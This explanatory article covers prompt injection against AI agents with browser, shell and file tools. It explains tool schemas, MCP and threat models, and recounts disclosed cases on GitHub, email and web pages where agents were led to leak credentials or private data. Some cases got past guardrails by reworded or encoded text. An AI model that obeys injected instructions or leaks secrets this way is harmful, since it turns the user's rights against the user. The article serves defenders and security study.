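# Prompt injection against AI agents with browser, shell and file tools, and what exposed tool schemas change

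## How agents use tools, and what a tool schema is

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a request, for example to open a web page or run a command. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which reads it and writes its next request. Agents now search the web, handle email and write software for their users. Much of what they read comes from strangers, and a stranger who hides instructions in a web page or a message may get the agent to work for the stranger instead of the user. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

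What an attacker can achieve this way depends on the agent's tools, which are the operations the program can carry out for the model. The program includes a schema for each tool in the model's input. The schema gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and a definition of each argument it takes, so that the model can request the tool in the correct format. Companies publish some schemas and researchers have extracted others, and an outsider who has them knows a good deal about what the agent can do. How much this helps an attacker depends on which decisions the schema determines and which ones other parts of the system determine.

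### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models. Every action comes from a program that reads what the model wrote. The sequence in that guide and the one in OpenAI's *Function calling* are nearly the same:

1. The program assembles the model's input, which engineers call the context. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool schemas and the user's request.
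2. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. One response can contain several calls.
3. The program picks out the name and the arguments and runs the code behind the tool, perhaps a database query or a file write.
4. The program sends the model a new request that contains everything so far, plus the call and its result.
5. The model writes another call or a final answer. The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools, or when it hits a limit.

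The fourth step matters most for security because a tool's result goes into the same context as the instructions that came before it. Anthropic's format even puts the result in a message with the user role, though in a block marked as a tool result.

Tool schemas also become part of the text the model reads. When a developer sends Anthropic a list of tools, Anthropic's servers combine the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into a single system prompt, using a template reproduced in Anthropic's *Define tools*. OpenAI likewise inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax its models have been trained on, and bills the developer for them as input. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formally describes a coding agent as a model, a set of tools and a prompt context. With each call, the agent appends the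 tool's description, the arguments and the returned result to that context. After a few rounds, the model is choosing its next call based on a single sequence of text that contains the words of the developer, the user, the tool's author and whoever wrote the page or file that the tool fetched.

Anthropic executes calls to web search, page fetching and a few other tools on its own servers, and a single request from the developer's program can set off several searches before any response comes back. Developers can inspect each call before it runs only for tools that their own program executes.

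### A schema and the call written from it

Take a tool that reports the weather. In Anthropic's format its schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report the current weather in one city. Gives no forecast.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "City and country" },
      "unit": { "type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
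    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The part under `input_schema` follows JSON Schema, a standard notation for the shape of structured data. Here it makes `city` a piece of text, restricts `unit` to two values, and lets a call leave out `unit` but not `city`. OpenAI names the same part `parameters`. If a user asks how warm it is in Lisbon, the model writes something like:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
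  "input": { "city": "Lisbon, Portugal", "unit": "celsius" }
}
```

The program finds the function for `get_weather`, calls it with the two arguments and adds the result to the context. The model never receives the function's code, only the schema and the results.

Anthropic and OpenAI both urge developers to write detailed tool schemas. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance and asks for at least three or four sentences on each tool, including when the model should not use it and what it does not return. OpenAI suggests an "intern test", in which the developer checks whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. Developers who follow this advice produce a compact manual for the agent that an outsider can read as easily as the model can.

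Anthropic writes and publishes the schemas for a few common jobs, including running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser. Developers supply only the code that executes the calls. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact schemas, and says that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. So a developer who wants to keep the shell tool's schema private has to write a different one, which Claude will probably call less reliably.

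### Well formed is not the same as authorised

The model needs the schema to determine which calls it can make and how to write them. The program can use the schema to check that a call is well formed, meaning that it includes the required arguments and that each has the right type, such as text or a number.

By default, a model tries to follow the schema but can write arguments that break it. Strict mode, which both companies offer, prevents this. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that while the model generates the call, the system restricts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) to those that keep the arguments within the schema. Strict mode guarantees only the form of the arguments. For example, if an email tool takes a recipient and a body, both as text, a message to a thief satisfies the schema just as a message to the user's accountant does.

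Permission checks separate from a tool's schema decide whether a call goes ahead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, users write permission rules that refer to tools by name, apart from the tools' definitions. In manual mode, the agent reads files inside the working directory without asking, but asks the user before reading files outside it. It also asks before running shell commands, except for a built-in set of read-only ones. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user. The read tool's schema is the same in every case, so an outsider who has studied it still does not know which reads will go through.

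A developer can still make a schema narrow enough to leave less to authorise. To improve accuracy, OpenAI's guide recommends not making the model fill in arguments that the program already has. If the user has picked an order from a menu, for example, the refund tool should take no order number, and the code should supply it. This also improves security, because text in the context cannot alter an argument that the model does not write. By contrast, an example tool elsewhere in the guide executes arbitrary Python code and accepts any string, so any restriction on that code must come from checks outside the schema.

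### How an agent discovers tools through MCP

A developer can write every schema by hand, but agents increasingly fetch them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools that separate programs offer. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, dates MCP to November 2024 and notes that models were calling outside functions well before then. MCP has since spread widely, with close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

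The standard divides the work among three roles, described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or code editor. It creates a client for each outside service, and each client connects to exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. A server can run on the user's own machine or on someone else's.

To learn what a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema much like the one above. The host then gives the model these definitions along with the user's request. When the model writes a call, the client may first ask the user to approve it. The client then sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and passes the result to the model. Beretta and colleagues give the example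 of a user who wants a summary of the security alerts for one computer. The model calls an alert-fetching tool with that computer's name, the server returns the raw alerts, and the model runs again to summarize them in a sentence for the user.

The July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake and session that older accounts describe, so a client can send `tools/list` as its first request. A server may show different tools to callers with different credentials, but it may not vary the list from one connection to the next, so a server that asks for no credentials gives every caller the same schemas. The list can also change over time, and a server can notify clients that ask for updates. A client may keep a copy for as long as the server allows, which is five minutes in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

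The Model Context Protocol specification, like Claude Code, separates checking the form of a tool call from authorising it. It requires servers to validate all tool inputs and also to implement proper access controls. It recommends, but does not require, that applications keep a human in the loop who can refuse a call. Beretta and colleagues observe that many users now approve tool calls wholesale.

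By design, no server can read the whole conversation or see into another server. The programs stay separate, but the separation weakens in the model's context, where the host loads the tool definitions of all connected servers together. A malicious server author can put instructions in its tool descriptions, an attack called tool poisoning. The specification covers part of this problem by requiring clients to treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

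### Browser, shell, file and deployment tools

Four kinds of tool recur in attacks on agents. A browser tool opens and reads web pages, and can click and type as a person would. A shell tool runs commands on a computer, with whatever rights the program has there. A file tool lets the model view, create and change files; Anthropic's *Text editor tool* is a published example. A deployment tool releases software for other people to use, for instance by sending code to a shared repository or starting a new version of a service.

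Browser, shell and file tools overlap. A shell can read a file, download a page and start a deployment, so removing the file tool but leaving the shell takes away very little of what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists its shell, text editor and browser tools as run by the client, so whoever operates the agent supplies the machine, the accounts and the restrictions.

### Threat models, sources and sinks

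Security engineers analyze such systems by writing a threat model. It records what needs protecting (the assets), who might attack and why, and what the attacker controls and knows. It also marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system into a more trusted one.

In a classroom exercise from UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, an agent reviews a pull request, a proposed code change, from an unknown contributor. The repository also contains a deploy credential, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions of the software. The agent plans to run the proposed tests and look up documentation online.

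The main asset here is the credential. The possible attacker is the contributor, who controls the proposed code and its comments, but not the user's request, the model or the program that runs the model. The contributor may also know the agent's tool schemas. The contributor's text crosses a trust boundary when the agent reads the pull request. This is hard to police because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in one context. The contributor's code also crosses a trust boundary when the tests run. This second crossing has little to do with language models, since the tests execute the code whether or not a comment has misled the agent.

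The text of the pull request is untrusted content, meaning any text or images in the model's context that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. A source is a place where untrusted content enters the agent, and a sink is a tool call that can cause harm. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes both terms from established security practice and defines them by what an attacker needs, which is a way to influence the system (a source) and a capability that "becomes dangerous in the wrong context" (a sink). The UT Austin slides compare prompt injection to older flaws such as SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form reaches a database as part of a command.

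In the exercise, the pull request is a source, and the shell command that runs the tests is a sink. The documentation lookup is both, because the page it returns may contain instructions and the URL it requests may contain private data. Mistakes are harder to reverse at some sinks than at others. Version control can undo a bad edit to a project file, but a leaked credential can't be made secret again.

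Threat models for agents differ most in what they assume the attacker can do. Xie and colleagues, who tested six coding agents, assume the attacker can study a copy of the same agent on their own computer. The attacker can also get the victim to connect the agent to an outside tool whose description and results the attacker writes. The attacker cannot change the model, has no administrator rights, and cannot directly call built-in tools such as the shell. The first aim is to recover the agent's hidden instructions and the descriptions of its built-in tools, and use them to tailor the attack that follows. The recovered schema shows what a shell call has to look like, but the attacker still needs the model to write the call.

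## What counts as a prompt injection, and why models follow one

A prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a language model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or developer it is working for. In the pull-request exercise, the contributor could attempt one by adding a code comment that told the reviewing agent to reveal the deploy credential. The attack is older than agents, and the first programs it worked on could only return text.

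### The name, and the direct and indirect forms

Preamble found the flaw in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack". The name caught on that September, when the software developer Simon Willison used it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) to describe an example by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was itself an instruction to drop the translation and output a joke phrase, which GPT-3 did. Willison has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term.

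Goodside wrote both the task and the sentence. In a real translation service, the developer writes the task and a customer types the sentence. A customer who types instructions that override the developer's is carrying out a direct prompt injection. This usually harms the developer, for instance when customers get the service to reveal its system prompt or do work it was not built for.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who isn't using the application puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the application later reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. This harms the recruiter, who is using the application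 and never sees the sentence.

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in their February 2023 paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, and demonstrated several working attacks on applications built on language models. Indirect injection has become the main concern for agents because they read so much text written by strangers.

### Jailbreaking

Both forms are easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. Coaxing a bare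 model into explaining how to make a weapon is therefore jailbreaking but not prompt injection, because there are no developer instructions to join to the user's text.

Usage of the term "prompt injection" still varies. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted speaker, such as the developer. An attack can also be both a jailbreak and an injection if a web page asks an agent for something that the model would refuse even to its own user.

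The distinction matters for defence because most actions requested in indirect injections are harmless in themselves. Agents routinely forward emails, upload files and run scripts for their users. A model that refuses every inherently dangerous request could therefore still forward a user's mail to a thief. Whether the action is harmful depends on who requested it, and the model has to infer that from the text in its context.

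### Why a model obeys text it was only asked to read

Chat models receive their input with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. Companies train their models to rank these roles, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and a tool's output informs the model without directing it. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. The model learned the ranking in training, and no separate mechanism stops it from following an instruction in a tool's output.

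Strict mode, by contrast, enforces a tool's schema regardless of the model's habits. Nobody has an equivalent that stops a sentence from influencing the model, and it's hard to see how one would work, because the model can't summarize a page without being influenced by it.

Ye and colleagues tested how well models keep track of the tags, and found that text that sounded like a user's looked much the same inside the models as text that came from a user. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from a model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only what the tags did to the model. The researchers then applied the probe to user messages from 200 real conversations. With the correct user tags, it classified the messages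 as user text. When the researchers wrapped the same messages in tool tags, as happens when an attacker's request arrives inside a web page, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that they were user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20 percent that they were tool output.

The confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent asked to summarize a web page found a request in it to send a private file elsewhere. Only the wording around the request varied. The agent complied in 2 percent of the trials where the probe rated the request least like user text, and in 70 percent of those where it rated the request most like user text. Some wordings explicitly attributed the request to the user, which might have persuaded the model in some other way, but the relationship also held among those wordings alone.

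This is good evidence for a mechanism, with some limits. The probes covered only four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues attacked also rejected a plain injection nearly every time. They explain that a model can resist in two ways. It can recognize that the text came from a tool and so carries no authority, which would work against any wording. Or it can recognize a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, which works until an attacker finds an unfamiliar one. They conclude that current models rely on the second, because attack success rates against the same models rise steeply once attackers adapt. An agent that relies on it also has to treat uploads in general as suspicious, including those its user wants.

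### SQL injection, which has a cure

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and the comparison is useful mostly for how the two attacks differ. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. A shop's website might use it to look up all orders under a customer's name. If the program builds the query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a name followed by more SQL, and the database runs that too.

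Programmers fix this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the value. The database parses the query before it uses the value, so the visitor's text can't change what the query does and is treated only as a customer name to search for.

A database processes the commands and values in a parameterised query separately. In David C's account, a language model only predicts the next token, even when a developer sends it a web page in a block marked as a tool result. He lists the usual remedies, which are to train the model to prefer instructions over data, to mark the data more clearly and to scan for known attacks. All of them try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. They lower the odds of an attack, but he thinks there is a good chance that nothing will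 ever prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

That judgement applies to present designs, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether new training methods could give models a clean internal separation between roles. No one has shown this yet, so developers building agents today have to plan for some injections getting through.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file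 as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and the customer got the compiler to use its permission for him. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's. The compiler had no way to state which one it was using for a given file.

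An agent is in much the same position, because it works with its user's files, accounts and credentials. A web page's author has no access to these, but if the page's text leads the model to write a tool call, the program executes that call with the user's rights. David C therefore advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer submits a capability for his output file along with the job, and a customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to submit. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. It never mixes them up, because a programmer wrote a fixed line of code for each.

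An agent has no such fixed lines. The model decides what to do by interpreting text, so it would choose whose authority to use the same way, and an effective injection corrupts that choice. This is why David C thinks that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed and language models cannot. Half of Hardy's idea still applies, because no text can make the agent overwrite the billing file if nobody gives the agent a capability for it.

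### Hard cases

Hardy's story suggests testing for prompt injection by asking whether an outsider's text decided something that only the user or the developer had the right to decide. This is a better test than suspicious wording, since an attacker can phrase a request as politely as anyone else. The hidden line in the CV clearly counts, because the recruiter never gave candidates a say in their own scores, but other cases are harder to judge.

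Programmers often tell an agent to do whatever an issue (a bug report or request on a project's website) asks. The issue is untrusted content, since anyone can file one in a public project, but the user has told the agent to follow it. If the issue reports that dates display wrongly and the agent fixes them, the issue's author has used only the authority that the user lent them. If the issue also asks the agent to post the contents of a credentials file in a public comment and the agent does so, that is an indirect prompt injection. The user's instruction let the issue's author request changes to the code, and nobody would read it as permission to reveal secrets as well.

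Even if the model knew exactly which words came from the issue, it would still have to judge from one short sentence how far the user's permission extends. Developers can do better by setting the limit outside the text, so that an agent working on an issue has no access to the credentials.

**A false claim about what the task requires.** Some injections leave the user's task in place and bend it. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked models to fill in a tool call for a product offer, using invented customer profiles. An added memo, standing in for text that an attacker had influenced, presented details such as age and income as necessary for the offer. In 90 of the test sessions a written policy prohibited sending those details, and in 40 of them the model included some anyway. (The researchers only captured the calls, so no data went anywhere.)

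The memo looked like information about the task rather than an order, but it counts as an injection because the policy, not the memo, determines what the tool may receive. By contrast, an agent that buys an overpriced camera because a web page gave a false price has fallen for ordinary fraud, since the user sent it to find prices and rely on what it found.

Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, built a software project that would infect a developer's computer although every file in it looked harmless (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*). The developer downloads the project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the project's package and tries to use it. The package stops with an error message that gives an initialization command, as many legitimate packages do, and the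 agent runs the command. The command starts a script that looks up a text record the attacker has attached to an internet domain name, then executes whatever the record contains. In the demonstration, the record's contents opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands with all the developer's rights.

Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, as does Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026). The label is defensible because the attacker wrote the setup notes and error message that the agent followed. But the developer had asked the agent to set up the project, which includes running its setup command. The malicious instructions went straight from the text record to the shell without the model reading them. A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would probably have run the same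 command, and so would many human programmers.

This is better called a Trojan horse, a program that does something harmful under cover of something useful. Hardy mentions it alongside the confused deputy, since anyone who runs a program lends it their authority. The remedy Hall and Engelbrecht propose fits this reading, because it has nothing to do with telling instructions from data. They want agents to show the user what a setup command will execute, including any script it starts and anything that script downloads. If the developer had asked only for a description of the project and the setup notes had still got the agent to run the command, it would clearly have been a prompt injection.

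Prompt injection is an attack, so harm that an agent causes with no attacker involved falls outside the term. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only copy of a photo archive, that is a plain mistake. A closer case is an agent that is summarizing a colleague's old notes, reads the line "delete the test database before Friday", and deletes the database. The model has treated text it was reading as an order, as it does in an injection, but the colleague wrote the line as a reminder to herself. A search for malicious text would find nothing. Withholding permission to delete databases during a summary would have prevented the loss whether the line came from a colleague or an attacker.

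## Documented hijacks through GitHub issues, emails and web pages

Attacks similar to the classroom exercise with the pull request have worked on commercial products. Researchers have got widely used agents to hand over credentials and private data by putting instructions in bug reports, emails and web pages. These were demonstrations, and the researchers usually told the vendors before publishing. Real attackers are trying similar methods, but the evidence is mostly the text they leave behind, and we can't tell from that text whether any agent obeyed it.

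### Issues and pull requests on GitHub

Software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone with an account can open an issue or a pull request on a public project. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can run a program whenever someone does, and some maintainers use it to run agents that sort new issues or review proposed code.

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack that made three such agents leak the credentials of the projects they worked for. He found it in Anthropic's agent and confirmed it in the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reposts his account. Guan called the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that hackers use to direct infected computers. GitHub takes the place of those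 servers, because the attacker's instructions arrive as a title, an issue or a comment, and the stolen data comes back the same way.

The first agent, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, checks pull requests for security flaws. It pasted each pull request's title into the model's prompt and started Claude Code with no limits on its tools and with all its own environment variables, which often include passwords. Guan opened a pull request whose title told Claude to run commands that would list those variables. Claude ran them and reported the results as a security finding, which the program posted as a comment containing the project's Anthropic API key and a GitHub access token. The same output went into the GitHub Actions log, where an attacker could collect it without leaving anything in the pull request's conversation.

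Google's Gemini CLI Action reads an issue's title, body and comments. The researchers opened an issue with instructions in the title, then added increasingly insistent comments until the agent posted its own API key as a comment on the issue.

GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for issues that a project member assigns to it, so here the attacker needs a member's help. The researchers got that help by hiding their instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub passes to the agent but does not display on the page. A member who read the issue would see only a harmless request for debugging.

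GitHub had given this agent three further safeguards, and each left a gap. One removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, but shell commands could still inspect other programs on the machine that held those secrets. A scanner checked the agent's outgoing code for tokens but recognized them only in their usual form. A firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to let the agent reach GitHub to deliver its work, and the agent sent out four credentials in an ordinary pull request.

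All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, but they changed little about what the agents could do:

| Agent | What starts it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Someone opens a pull request | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100, blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
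| Gemini CLI Action | Someone opens an issue or comments on one | Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the system prompt |
| Copilot Agent | A project member assigns it an issue | GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |

Anthropic told Guan that its reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". He did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, but he expects the attack to work again with different text because the reviewer still has far more tools than a review needs. GitHub called the exposed variables an architectural limitation. A month earlier, it had published a roadmap for GitHub Actions that included narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic, Techzine reported in *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. None of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned the flaw a CVE, an entry in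 the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, according to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. Maintainers who rely on such notices to decide what to update would have missed the flaw.

Guan's attack differs from the CV and web page attacks of earlier sections mainly in what triggers it. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait until a user asks an agent to read it. On GitHub, opening the issue or pull request can start the agent, so the attacker chooses the moment and the victim does nothing. No user is present to refuse a tool call or notice a strange answer. The agent also replies in public, so the attacker can see whether the attempt failed and try again with another comment, as the researchers did with Gemini.

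By default, GitHub Actions withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the project. This limits the attack, because outsiders usually propose code from forks. Maintainers can choose a trigger that supplies the secrets anyway. Guan notes that some projects do this but does not estimate how many, so the number exposed to the pull-request version of his attack is unknown.

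**GitLost.** An attacker can also use an agent to reach data unrelated to the project where the attacker's text appears. In *GitLost*, a report for Noma Security dated 6 July 2026, Levi examined GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams describe an automated task in plain language and have an agent based on Claude or Copilot carry it out. Levi's test workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and could post a comment in reply.

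The attacker only needed to open an issue in one of the organization's public repositories. Levi's issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent then fetched a file from a public repository and another from a private one, and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried variations until a small change in wording got past them. The repositories were Levi's own test projects, and *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed use of the flaw by real attackers.

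In February 2026 the cloud security company Orca Security published **RoguePilot**, an attack that only required the victim to open a GitHub Codespace from an issue. Codespaces are ready-made cloud workspaces with Copilot built in, and when one was opened this way, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca hid its instructions in an HTML comment in that description, so the developer saw a normal feature request.

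Copilot could run terminal commands and read and create files in the workspace. Its file tools were supposed to stay inside the project's folder, but the hidden instructions had it load a pull request, prepared by Orca, that contained a link to a file outside that folder. The file held the workspace's GitHub token, which gave read and write access to the repository. Copilot read the token through the link, then created a file containing a web address with the token in it. The code editor contacted that address automatically.

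The editor makes some network requests on its own, so Copilot could leak data by creating a file, without calling a tool that sends data. A threat model that listed only the agent's tools would have missed this route. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw after Orca reported it, according to The Hacker News.

### Emails

Anyone with a person's email address can send them a message that their agent may read. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question that brought up this email, Copilot could follow the instructions and put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The program displaying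 the answer then fetched the image, which sent the data to the attacker. As in RoguePilot, the software around the model made this request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

Researchers at the security company Radware later developed ShadowLeak, an attack that took Gmail data through Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches and reads on the user's behalf. According to BeyondMachines, the attack required only one crafted email and no clicks from the user. EchoLeak had depended on the victim's own program to load an image, but ShadowLeak ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or company network could not detect the data leaving.

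In the most recent case, an email's content ran as code in Manus, a general-purpose agent now owned by Meta. According to Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks*, Manus works in its own cloud machine, with full administrator rights in the shell and unrestricted network access, and connects to accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described how Salt Labs researchers had tested its Gmail connection.

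The Salt Labs researchers' first email contained a hidden prompt, which Manus identified as malicious and reported to its owner. The researchers concluded that Manus had begun to act on the prompt and stopped only because a safety mechanism recognized the action as dangerous. They then looked for content that the mechanism would not recognize in time, and after several failures they sent harmless JavaScript in a rare encoding. Manus ran the code on its server, apparently while trying to decode it, and warned its owner afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and Manus no longer runs code from such an email.

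The test stole nothing, but it showed that an email could start code on a machine with access to the owner's accounts. Prompt injection in the strict sense may have played only a small part. If Manus ran the code by accident while decoding it, the email did not persuade the model to run it, and the flaw is closer to SQL injection. A better warning system would not have helped, because Manus had to interpret the text before it could issue a warning, and the code ran first.

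Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier demonstration in which a more conventional injection got Manus to call the tool that opens a port on its machine to the public internet. Manus made the call without asking the user to confirm it.

### Web pages

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by a security firm in January 2026, divides such a system into four trust zones. They are the conversation with the agent, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a separate zone) and the rest of the internet. Nearly every tool moves data from one zone to another, and Trail of Bits sorts the harmful movements into four classes:

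| Class | What happens | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the conversation | A document led the agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| CTX_IN | Private data from the user's websites enters the conversation | The agent read the user's name from a site where the user was logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the conversation changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent opened a sign-in link that logged the user into an attacker's account |
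| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation leaves in an outside request | The agent put part of the chat into a web address and opened it |

Injection alone can misinform a user. Combined with CTX_OUT, it leaks the conversation, and with CTX_IN as well, it also leaks whatever the agent can read on the user's other sites. The same-origin policy in browsers has long prevented code on one website from reading the user's data on another. The agents that Trail of Bits tested got around this policy because they read pages with the user's own login cookies. A page on one site could therefore get the agent to fetch private data from a second site and send it to a third.

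Trail of Bits also sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarize the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations and sent them out. The attacker could do this without a website of their own, while the user stayed on a site they trusted. The sign-in link does not expose any data at first, but the user believes they are in their own account and may enter private information into one that the attacker controls.

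In each case the user only had to make an ordinary request, usually for a summary. Trail of Bits did not name the browsers because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish a flaw. Users of agentic browsers can't tell from the report whether theirs was affected or has been fixed.

A tool that only reads pages can also leak data. In July 2026 Willison described a demonstration against Claude's page-fetching tool, which could follow links on the pages it had fetched. Instructions on the attackers' site directed Claude to look up the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, so the sequence of requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made them harder to find. Anthropic said it paid no bounty because it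 had already found the problem itself. It then stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages, which blocks this route even if the model doesn't recognize the trick.

In August 2026, Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Zenity Labs researchers had used prompt injection against Claude's browser extension to take over accounts. Some services let people log in through a link sent by email, so an attacker whose injected instructions give access to the user's Gmail can read the link and log in as the user. Zenity took over an X account this way and found that Claude's own website was also vulnerable. A stolen Claude account might also give access to the Google Drive, Slack and GitHub accounts connected to it.

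The following month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had asked Claude Code to summarize a page and got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80 percent of attempts. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed, which is close to what the company told Guan about its code reviewer. That position leaves the user or developer to restrict the agent.

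**Claude for Chrome.** In July 2026, Manifold Security found a flaw in the same browser extension that involves no injected text. The attack comes from another extension that the user has installed and that can run code on Claude's website. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) explains that outside code could once pass Claude any prompt, but in May Anthropic limited it to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

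Claude for Chrome starts one of these tasks when the user clicks a particular button, but it did not check whether a person had made the click, so the rogue extension could fake one. The attack is a case of the confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but it is not a prompt injection, because the prompt that followed the click was Anthropic's own.

By default, the extension asks the user to approve the task before it reads anything. In the optional "Act without asking" mode, it starts the task without approval, and Manifold raised its severity rating from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10 for users who had turned this mode on. The Hacker News confirmed the flaw in the current version, and Anthropic had not released a fix by 14 July. Manifold showed that the task would start, but neither Manifold nor *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described any theft of real users' mail.

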